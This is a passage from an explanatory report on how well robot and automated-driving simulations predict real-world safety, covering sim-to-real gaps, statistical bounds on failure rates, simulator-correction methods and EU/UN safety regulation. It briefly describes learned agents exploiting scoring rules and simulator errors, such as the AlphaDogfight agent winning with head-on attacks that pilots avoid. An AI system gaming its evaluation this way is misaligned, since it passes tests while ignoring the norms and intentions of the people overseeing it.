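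The researchers chose these cases because they were dangerous or nearly so, so the results are not failure rates. If we applied them to all the simulated cases anyway, the 2% that failed in simulation would produce real violations in 0.02 × 5/8, or about 1% of all cases, and the 98% that passed would produce them in 0.98 × 1/15, or about 7%. The second figure is probably far too high, since ten of those 15 runs used cases close to failure. But even a low rate of real violations among the cases that pass in simulation can produce more violations than all the cases that fail there.

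*Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes a cheaper check that needs no test track. Its algorithm searches a labeled collection of real driving images for scenes that match a simulated failure, so engineers can see whether the car's perception also fails on the real images. In a test with 700 images and five kinds of scene, the algorithm found every match that three people had agreed on, and several that they had missed. The test didn't measure how many simulated failures also occur in reality. Also, still images can't show how a car's actions change what happens next.

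### What driving studies measure

A simulator can be wrong in two ways. *False confidence* means that the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a *false alarm* is the reverse. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence can lead them to deploy an unsafe robot.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measure the gap between simulated and real driving tests or try to reduce it. They sorted the measurements into four families:

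| Family of measurements | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings and perception | 107 |
| Driving behavior, such as speed and path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used measurements from two or more families, nine from three or more, and three from all four. This matters because a difference between simulation and reality affects a test result only if it changes how the car drives. More realistic images may not change the driving, while a small timing error can determine whether a car stops before a crosswalk. Even a study that measures several families may not trace how a difference affects the driving and then the test result, and Lambertenghi and colleagues couldn't determine how many studies did.

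Estimating real failure rates requires paired simulated and real trials that report all four combinations of passing and failing, with routine cases separate from those near the pass mark. Fremont's group came close to providing this. Of the 8 runs that failed in simulation, 3 passed in the real trial, and of the 15 that passed in simulation, 1 failed in the real trial.

### Whether simulators rank policies correctly

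For robot arms, researchers usually test several policies in simulation and on hardware, then check whether the policies that do better in simulation also do better on hardware.

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) is the most relevant test because people gave the demonstrations inside the simulator. They remotely operated a simulated low-cost arm through 3,629 runs of tasks such as placing one object between two others. Four learned policies and a language-model agent then ran both in simulation and on the real arm, without any real training data from that setup. The five ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real arm, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But every success rate was higher in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points.

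Simulated and real outcomes agreed in 56% to 91% of paired trials. Where they disagreed, 57 trials succeeded only in simulation and 10 succeeded only on the real arm, so simulation missed real failures much more often than it predicted failures that didn't happen.

Other simulators underestimate success. Both policies in *GSWorld* (2025) learned only from real data and did worse in simulation than on the robot. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points too low in all but one comparison. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports much larger differences. One possible reason is that policies tend to do better in the kind of environment where they learned, although in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies trained on real data scored slightly higher in a learned simulator than on the robot.

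| Study | Real success | Simulated success | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok, five policies | Varied | 9 to 31 points too high | Identical |
| *GSWorld*, two policies, average of four tasks | 50%, 55% | 41%, 43.5% | Same order |
| *SimFoundry*, three policies stacking dishes | 100%, 100%, 40% | 34%, 64%, 0% | No reversals |

In the *SimFoundry* example, the correlation between real and simulated success was 0.88, but one policy that always succeeded on the real robot succeeded only 34% of the time in simulation. Correlation ignores constant offsets and changes of scale, so it can't show whether a success rate is accurate. Two policies that both always succeeded on the real robot also differed by 30 points in simulation.

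Agreement also depends on the task and the simulator. *X2Real* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 on general tasks, which fell to 0.74 when the researchers included three tasks that required precision. Hickok cites a study with 1,115 real runs in which SIMPLER, a well-known simulator for testing robot arms, did a poor job of ranking five policies. A laboratory may therefore need to recheck a simulator that worked for another laboratory's arm and tasks.

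A policy can also behave differently in simulation and on a real robot even when its success rates are similar. In one *X2Real* task, a policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones. The real arm moved smoothly and succeeded on its first try, while the simulated arm often needed several attempts. An engineer who wanted to know how gently the real arm handles objects would learn little from the simulated runs.

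In a small comparison, Quach and colleagues tested two networks for color-choosing drones in simulation and in real flight. The simulator ranked the two networks correctly, but it overestimated success in the same room by 21 percentage points for the better network and about 60 for the worse one. Subtracting 21 points from the worse network's simulated success rate would have predicted 51%, about four times the real 12.5%.

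### What a run of successes can prove

Real trials have no such bias if they match the intended use, but engineers usually have few of them. Suppose a robot fails with probability q in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

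| Real trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The event-camera drone's five successful flights were therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost half. In 60 trials, a single failure raises the bound from 4.9% to 7.7%.

A good robot can easily fail such a test. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and a robot with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing them all without one. Engineers who want a good robot to pass reliably need either many more trials or a less strict target.

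For cars, the required distances become impractical. Suppose people have one fatal crash per 150 million kilometers. A self-driving car would have to drive about 450 million kilometers without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Lambertenghi and colleagues also say that hundreds of millions of kilometers are needed, and note that software changes can require new evidence.

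### Bounds from simulated runs

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give bounds for any number of failures. If k of n runs fail, the upper bound is the largest failure rate q′ for which

P( at most k failures in n runs ) ≥ δ

where δ is the accepted chance of error, such as 5%. With no failures, this gives the formula above. It works for any robot or policy, however complicated, because it uses only the number of runs and failures.

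The same approach can bound a distance. If engineers record the rover's closest approach to a person in each of 59 runs, they can be 95% confident that in at least 95% of runs the rover stays at least as far away as the smallest recorded distance. This is useful for checking the 1.5-meter limit, because a pass/fail count doesn't distinguish a run that stayed 1.51 meters away from one that stayed 4 meters away.

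Vincent and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated robots. Their two main assumptions are that the runs are independent draws from the same distribution and that the simulator matches reality exactly. They acknowledge that neither ever holds exactly in practice, and show how to allow for a mismatch between the simulator and reality. If the real failure rate is at most α higher than the simulated one, engineers can add α to the bound.

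With 10,000 simulated runs and no failures, the upper bound on the simulated failure rate is 0.03%. If α is 5 percentage points, the bound for the real robot is 5.03%. Another million simulated runs could lower that bound by at most 0.03 percentage points. α is difficult to find and requires evidence from the real robot. Even if 60 paired trials include no case of false confidence, the 3/n rule still gives an upper bound of about 5% on its rate.

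Choosing among policies also weakens the bounds. If engineers test ten policies and report only the one with the lowest bound, their 95% confidence can fall to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To keep 95% overall, each bound needs about 99.5% confidence, which changes the rule from 3/n to about 5.3/n. Testing the chosen policy on new runs would also avoid the problem.

### Correcting simulation with paired trials

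Engineers can estimate the simulator's average error and subtract it instead of guessing α. *Prediction-powered inference* is a general method for doing this when predictions are easy to produce but reliable measurements are few. For example, astronomers can have software classify a huge number of galaxy images, have people check a small sample, and use that sample to correct the software's overall count.

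Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the idea to robot arms in a method called SureSim:

1. Draw a large set of test cases from the conditions in which the robot will work.
2. Run all of them in simulation.
3. Choose some of them at random and run those on the real robot too.
4. Take the average simulated result and add the average real-minus-simulated difference from the paired trials.

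In its simplest form, the estimate is

real success ≈ (1/N) · Σ f_j + (1/n) · Σ (Y_i − f_i)

where f is a simulated result, Y is a real result, N is the number of additional simulated runs and n is the number of pairs. The first part is precise but biased, and the second corrects the bias. If a simulator overestimates success by 10 points on average, the correction will be close to −10 points.

The standard error, which measures the typical size of the estimate's random error, is approximately

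√( Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n )

More simulated runs shrink only the first term. The second term depends on the number of real trials and on how much the simulator's error varies from case to case. An error that is the same in every case is easy to correct, even if it is large.

Random selection in step 3 matters because, if engineers ran only the easy cases on hardware, the correction would reflect the simulator's error on those cases alone.

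### A worked example

Suppose the rover completes 60 paired trials, succeeding in 54 in simulation and 48 in reality. The simulated success rate is therefore 10 percentage points too high in these trials. If engineers run another 5,000 simulated cases and 88% succeed, the corrected estimate of real success is 88 − 10 = 78%. The real trials alone would give an estimate of 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/60) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points.

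How much the simulated runs help depends on how the results pair up. Here are two possibilities with the same totals:

| | All disagreements in one direction | Disagreements in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in both | 48 | 46 |
| Succeeded only in simulation | 6 | 8 |
| Succeeded only in reality | 0 | 2 |
| Failed in both | 6 | 4 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.090 | 0.157 |
| Standard error | 0.039 | 0.051 |
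| Equivalent number of real trials | 105 | 61 |

The variance of the difference is the share of pairs that disagree minus the square of the average difference. In the first column, this is 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09. Simulated success is about 90%, so the simulated results also have a variance of 0.09, and the standard error is √(0.09/5,000 + 0.09/60) ≈ 0.039. Reaching the same precision without simulation would take about 105 real trials, 45 more than the 60 used here.

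In the second column, the simulator is just as biased on average, but the simulated and real results differ in four more trials, so the 5,000 simulated runs add only about as much information as one more real trial. An engineer who knew only the two totals, 54 and 48, couldn't tell which case applied, so a study should report the full table.

Giving the simulated results less weight partly solves this problem. In the second column, a weight of one half would make the 60 trials worth about 70. The control variates method chooses the weight from the data, but Badithela and colleagues found that its confidence intervals could miss the true value more often than they should.

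### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with two policies on a real Franka arm, using about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The first policy had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on other objects. The second was π0, a general-purpose model that they trained further on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 paired trials and between 700 and about 2,100 additional simulated objects.

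| Policy | Correlation between paired results | Variance of real results | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The correlation in the first column of the worked example is about 0.67, close to the tomato policy's, but the estimated saving is larger. The estimates differ because SureSim's intervals keep their stated confidence even with small samples, while the standard error formula relies on an approximation that works best with large ones. Real projects will therefore probably see savings closer to SureSim's.

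In the last row, π0 scored 98% on average, so there was almost no variation for the simulator to predict. This is a serious limitation for safety because a robot nearly ready for use should rarely fail. As the robot improves, simulated runs may contribute less to the estimate just when engineers need more precision.

A simulator that ranks policies perfectly can also be useless for this kind of correction. In *SO-101 Bench*, simulated and real outcomes disagreed in 44% of pairs for at least one policy. Even with the largest reported bias, 31 points, the variance of the difference between paired outcomes would be 0.44 − 0.31² ≈ 0.34. The variance of a single pass/fail outcome can't exceed 0.25, so adding simulated results at full weight would make that policy's estimate less precise.

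Chance contributes to such disagreements. If a robot succeeds 80% of the time in every case and the simulator matches that rate exactly, a single simulated run and a single real run will still disagree 32% of the time. Badithela and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions for each real one. They also used the same random seed in simulation and reality, because their tomato policy chooses actions partly at random.

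Matching the starting conditions carefully also helps. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes overlaying the simulated starting scene on the live camera image so a person can move the real objects into place. With many simulated runs, the correlations between its simulated and real success rates were at least 0.897.

### Failures missing from the simulator

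Suppose the real yard has a glass gate that the rover's sensors can't detect, and the simulated yard has no gate. In 2% of real deliveries, the rover reaches the gate when it is closed and usually hits it. Simulated runs of those deliveries all succeed, and running more of them won't reveal the collisions.

Prediction-powered inference can correct for the gate only if the paired trials include it. There is a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) that none of 60 randomly chosen trials does. The engineers would then have no sign of the problem, and the standard error would not reflect it. If every simulated run succeeds, simulation does not make the estimate more precise, because the difference between real and simulated results has the same variance as the real results.

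Once someone suspects the gate, engineers can close it deliberately, run 20 real trials, and multiply the failure rate by how often the rover meets a closed gate in normal use. If the rover hits the gate in 12 of 20 trials and meets a closed gate 2% of the time, the gate adds about 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The 2% has to come from records of the real yard. Without it, the staged trials would show only that the gate is dangerous. Engineers could also add the gate to the simulator, which would make simulated runs useful for estimating this failure too.

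### A separate estimate for objective failures

A correction for success rates can't be reused for objective failures. In the *CRITICHACK* drawer trials, the Robometer policies' success rate fell by about a third on the real arm, but their wrong-drawer rate barely changed. Reducing the simulated wrong-drawer rate by the same proportion would have predicted about 16%, but the actual rate was 24%.

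To see how much a success estimate can hide, suppose all six disagreements in the worked example were successes only in simulation. The six runs that failed in both settings consist of two trips to the wrong place and four breakdowns. Here are two ways the other six real failures could turn out:

| | Rover A | Rover B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 48 | 48 |
| Real competence failures | 7 | 10 |
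| Real objective failures | 5 | 2 |
| Simulated objective failures | 2 | 2 |

Both rovers have the same estimated success rate and the same standard error. To tell them apart, engineers can repeat the calculation with 1 for an objective failure and 0 for anything else. If 3% of the 5,000 additional simulated runs end in the wrong place, the estimated rate of objective failure is 3 + 5 = 8% for rover A, with a standard error of about 3 points, and 3% for rover B.

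Because the simulated and real labels agreed in all 60 pairs, the formula gives rover B a standard error of about 0.2 points, which is far too small. By the 3/n rule, up to about 5% of cases could be objective failures that occur only in reality, so rover B's true rate could be as high as 8%. When failures are rare, engineers should use exact bounds like those of Vincent and colleagues instead of the standard error.

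The labels must also mean the same thing in simulated and real trials. A simulator can record exactly which object the robot moved, while a person watching the real trial may write only "failed". SureSim's tests scored how far the arm got with grasping and placing, which measures competence. Estimating objective failures would require separate labels, like those for the first hardware trials.

A breakdown can also hide an objective failure. If a rover gets stuck in gravel, we can't tell whether it would have gone to the flag or the wall. An upper bound on the share of competent runs that are objective failures should therefore count only competent runs. In the drawer trials with the Robometer policies, 50 of the 120 real runs were competent. If none of those 50 had gone to the wrong drawer, the upper bound would have been about 3/50, or 6%, rather than the 2.5% we would get by counting all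 120 runs.

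## Using simulator evidence in a safety claim

After estimating a robot's failure rate, engineers still have to persuade someone that the robot may work among people, usually with a *safety case*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists its parts as claims, arguments and evidence. For the rover, one claim might be that it stays at least 1.5 meters from people in the yard. The test logs are the evidence, and the argument explains why simulated runs and 60 real deliveries help predict how the rover will behave on next month's deliveries.

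### The chain from a simulated run to a real yard

A simulated result supports a claim about the real yard only if every link in this chain holds:

| Link | Evidence that supports it | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Defined operating conditions | A written list of surfaces, weather, light, speeds and kinds of people, checked against records of the yard | Someone applies results from dry pavement to wet leaves |
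| A simulator validated for those conditions | Comparisons of simulated and measured braking, sensor readings and delays | The simulated rover stops sooner than the real one |
| Adequate scenario coverage | A record of which combinations of conditions and hazards the engineers simulated | 10,000 successful runs are nearly the same delivery |
| Agreement with real trials | Paired trials, with failures labeled by type | The simulator misses failures that occur on hardware |
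| Monitoring after release | Incident reports, along with the number of deliveries | The yard or the software changes and nobody notices the effect |

Regulators of self-driving cars call the conditions in the first row the *operational design domain*.

Most evidence strengthens only one or two links. Gronauer's group tested the simulator itself by replaying logged drone flights in it. The event-camera drone's five real flights provide only a little evidence of performance on hardware. Another million simulated deliveries can improve coverage without making the simulator any more accurate. Domain randomization is a training method, so it provides no evidence until someone tests the resulting policy.

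Simulator evidence can also support a claim about a robot's competence without supporting one about its objectives. For example, a simulator can predict stopping distances well but fail to reveal a flaw in the robot's objectives if the simulated pedestrians always step aside.

### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest useful claim is that testing found a defect. One simulated run in which the rover drives at a child is enough to start an investigation, and repeating it on hardware with a dummy can confirm the problem, as it did for Fremont's group. This claim doesn't require knowing how often the problem occurs or how accurate the simulator is in other situations. Finding no defects is much weaker evidence, because the search may have missed some.

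A stronger claim is that version B of the software is no worse than version A. Engineers can run both versions on the same simulated cases and count the cases that only one version fails. Suppose that out of 2,000 cases, 30 fail only with A and 24 fail only with B. B's simulated failure rate is then 0.3 percentage points lower than A's, and with a one-sided 95% bound, it is at most 0.3 points higher. B passes if the engineers decided beforehand to tolerate an increase of 0.5 points.

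Simulator errors that affect both versions equally cancel out of this comparison, but errors that favor one version don't. If the simulator underestimates A's real failure rate by 10 points and B's by 12, then B's real failure rate is 1.7 points higher than A's. This could easily happen if B trained for longer in the same simulator, because it had more opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors.

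The strongest claim, that the fielded robot's harm rate is below a limit, requires the whole chain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the rule for approving fully automated vehicles, suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, although manufacturers may justify another measure. By the 3/n rule, showing directly that vehicles meet this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving 12 hours a day would need almost seven years, and its software would probably change many times in that period.

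### What the European Union requires of a simulator

The EU rule covers automated passenger and goods vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between hubs or park themselves. Manufacturers may use simulation to support their safety argument, particularly for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or road. They must first show that the simulator is credible for that use. In outline, they have to:

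1. State what the simulator is for, what it assumes and where its limits are.
2. Document the data behind it and the competence of the people who validate and use it.
3. Check the code, estimate numerical errors and find out which parameters affect the results most.
4. Compare simulated results with real measurements, such as speeds, positions or the moment when braking starts, and justify the remaining difference.
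5. Estimate the uncertainty in the results and add a safety margin where necessary.

The assessment then defines the uses for which the simulator counts as credible. A simulator validated for dry roads would not automatically be acceptable for fog. The European Commission sets no general threshold for how closely simulation must match reality. The manufacturer chooses the threshold and has to explain why it is good enough for the test.

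Simulation can't replace the required physical tests. The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of them, except those outside the vehicle's operating conditions. For example, the vehicle must keep its lane for at least five minutes and avoid a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a dummy cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. The authority chooses the combinations of speeds, targets and road curves, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the vehicle to a known test.

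After release, the manufacturer must report safety-critical events without delay and certain other problems within a month. A yearly report must also show that performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before approval. An engineer could use these reports to check both the vehicle and the simulator's predictions.

The rule requires the vehicle to keep appropriate distances, anticipate what pedestrians might do and avoid disrupting traffic. Its definition of malfunctioning includes unintended behavior "with respect to its design intent", so the designers' intentions count too. But the rule doesn't require a manufacturer to compare how a learned policy drives with how its human demonstrators drove. If the demonstrators always left cyclists 2 meters and the car learned to leave 1.5, an authority could approve it as long as 1.5 meters was an appropriate distance.

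In March 2026, an amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, added requirements for automated valet parking, including a top speed of 30 km/h, but left the part on simulator credibility unchanged.

### The United Nations rules and their status

A UN forum adopted the first global framework for automated driving on June 24, 2026, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). The framework has two regulations with different legal effects.

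The first, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, does not automatically become national law. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, each participating country starts its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and can decline if it gives its reasons in writing. (NHTSA is the US road safety regulator.)

The second, UN Regulation No. 185, sets shared requirements for approving vehicles. In a notice dated July 30, 2026, the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft. It would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries objected within six months, so it was not yet in force in December 2026. Some companies were already preparing for it to take effect in January 2027.

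GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces reports of UN meetings, describes regulations that rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on fixed pass-fail tests. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post from a company that sells testing software, quotes a requirement that the combined coverage of simulation, track tests and road tests be sufficient to support the safety case. A manufacturer could therefore use simulation to cover situations it can't stage on a track, but those are also the situations in which it has the least real data to check the simulator against.

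The draft global regulation compares the vehicle with a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, argues that regulators need to specify how to measure this, because a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough by itself. The hypothetical driver is also not the person who supplied the training data, so a learned policy could meet the benchmark and still drive differently from its demonstrators. That difference might be an improvement if the demonstrators were careless.

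The UN is also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in its other vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants have not yet agreed on how to grade a simulator's credibility or how large the safety margins should be.

### Rules for other robots, aircraft and weapons

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. It requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe particular tests or an acceptable failure rate. Developers also have to track *safety performance indicators*, measurements that can show when an assumption in the safety case is wrong. If the rover's safety case assumes that people rarely step out in front of it, one indicator could be the number of emergency stops per 100 deliveries.

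The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one. Developers have to define the operating conditions, show that the training data represent them, and verify the trained model again once it runs on its intended hardware. The guidance includes supervised learning, and therefore behavior cloning, but leaves reinforcement learning for later work.

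For many drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, European operators use a risk assessment method called SORA. They need stronger evidence as the risk rises, from a simple declaration up to third-party validation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules in August 2025 that would let manufacturers declare that a drone meets accepted industry standards. Those standards would then largely determine how much simulation could contribute.

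US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including against opponents who adapt. It also requires these weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so must stop or get further input from its operator.

| Rule or guidance | Role of simulation | Physical evidence | Does it address human intention? |
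|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Supports the safety argument if credible | Required track and road tests | Design intent and driving norms |
| UN rules on automated driving | Part of the combined evidence if credible | Track and road tests | Comparison with a careful driver |
| UL 4600 | Allowed if the developer justifies relying on it | No fixed tests; the safety case must justify the mix | Only if the developer makes it a claim |
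| European aviation guidance | One way to verify a model | Verification on the intended hardware | Through the system's requirements |
| SORA, for drones | Accepted if the simulated environment is shown to be valid | Depends on the risk and the safety measure | Mainly limits on the operation |
| Directive 3000.09 | Can support testing | Realistic developmental and operational tests | Intentions of commanders and operators |

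The weapons directive addresses intention most directly, but it concerns the people using the weapon. None of these documents appears to require comparing a learned policy with the people who demonstrated the task. An engineer who wants evidence from that comparison has to add a claim about it to the safety case.

### The X-62A, from simulation to flight

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can fly it. In a program run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, software agents trained in simulation flew the aircraft in mock dogfights. The case shows how engineers moved learned behavior to a dangerous machine. But because the agents learned mainly through reinforcement learning, not from demonstrations, it doesn't test whether a demonstrator's preferences survive that move.

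At DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gun fights. It made aggressive head-on gun attacks, which US pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision. The contest's scoring allowed these attacks, so the agent could win while ignoring a norm its opponent had learned. The same behavior would be a failure in a real training exercise.

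Agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents. This exposed the software to real flight without risking a real collision with the opponent. By September 2023, an agent was flying against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft began with defensive maneuvers and built up to nose-to-nose encounters, in which they came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

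After the first flights, DARPA's program manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Making and testing changes quickly helped the project, but it complicates a safety case because results from an early version may not apply to a later one.

Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off, and the aircraft's monitoring could return control to them if the aircraft exceeded set limits. DARPA said the pilots didn't need to use the switch during the dogfights.

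The flights were a major technical achievement and good evidence that the team could find and correct differences between simulation and flight, but they can't establish a low failure rate. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software under similar conditions and none had failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 13% per flight. The flights also don't show how safe the agents would be without a pilot on board.

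### How far to trust simulated evidence

Many dangerous situations are too rare to wait for and too risky to stage. *Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022) points out that real-world testing across changing environments and unusual cases would be prohibitively expensive and dangerous. In a simulator, engineers can make a child run out from behind a truck 1,000 times, varying the speed and the light. If the robot fails such a test, its developers learn something useful and no one is hurt.

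Critics worry about hazards that the simulator leaves out, such as the glass gate in the rover's yard. A credibility assessment may not reveal them, and monitoring after release may find them only when the robot hits something, so the first real deliveries should be supervised even if the simulated results are excellent.

Another concern is that developers often validate their own simulators, even though they have a product to sell and know which comparisons make the simulator look good. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment. It also wants companies to report how far their vehicles drive, because a crash count is hard to interpret without the distance.

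The EU rule deals with this only partly. The authority must review the manufacturer's evidence about the simulator and may run its own physical tests, but it doesn't have to use them to check the simulator. It also isn't allowed to replace the manufacturer's judgment of the simulation team's competence with its own. The required vehicle tests provide some independent evidence but cover far fewer situations than the simulator.

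In a stronger check, the developer would freeze the simulator and the robot's software, then an outside assessor would choose the paired trials. The developer would have to submit the simulated results before anyone ran the real trials. This would prevent the developer from adjusting the simulator to match known results, and it would take little more testing than ordinary paired trials.

These criticisms matter most for claims about harm rates. Once engineers reproduce a simulated defect on hardware, it hardly matters who built the simulator or what else it leaves out. FIA, the international motoring federation, is similarly cautious in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcoming the new UN rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as final proof that the technology works.

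### Rewriting a claim that is too strong

Suppose the rover's developers have run 10,000 simulated deliveries and 60 real ones. It never came within 1.5 meters of a person in either. They write:

> Extensive testing proves that our rover is safe around people and drives just as its human operators would.

The real deliveries all took place in one paved yard, in dry daylight and at no more than 2 meters per second. The developers chose them at random from the yard's ordinary work. They never compared the rover's passing distances with those of the operators who demonstrated the task. A claim that fits this evidence would read:

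> In 60 randomly chosen deliveries in the north yard, in dry daylight and at up to 2 meters per second, the rover running software version 4.2 never came within 1.5 meters of a person. With 95% confidence, it would do so in at most 4.9% of deliveries under the same conditions. It also kept this distance in 10,000 simulated deliveries, but we have not used them to lower the 4.9% figure. We have not tested rain, darkness or other yards, and we have not compared the rover's behavior with that of its operators. This claim does not cover later software versions.

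The developers could legitimately use the simulated runs to say more about particular hazards, such as people stepping out from behind a hedge, if they had validated the simulator for those cases. They would have to compare the rover with its operators in the same situations before claiming that it drives like them.

The revised claim also makes the remaining risk easier to see. At 40 deliveries a day, a rate of 4.9% would mean about two violations a day. That might be acceptable in a trial where someone walks beside the rover with a stop button, but not if the rover works alone.
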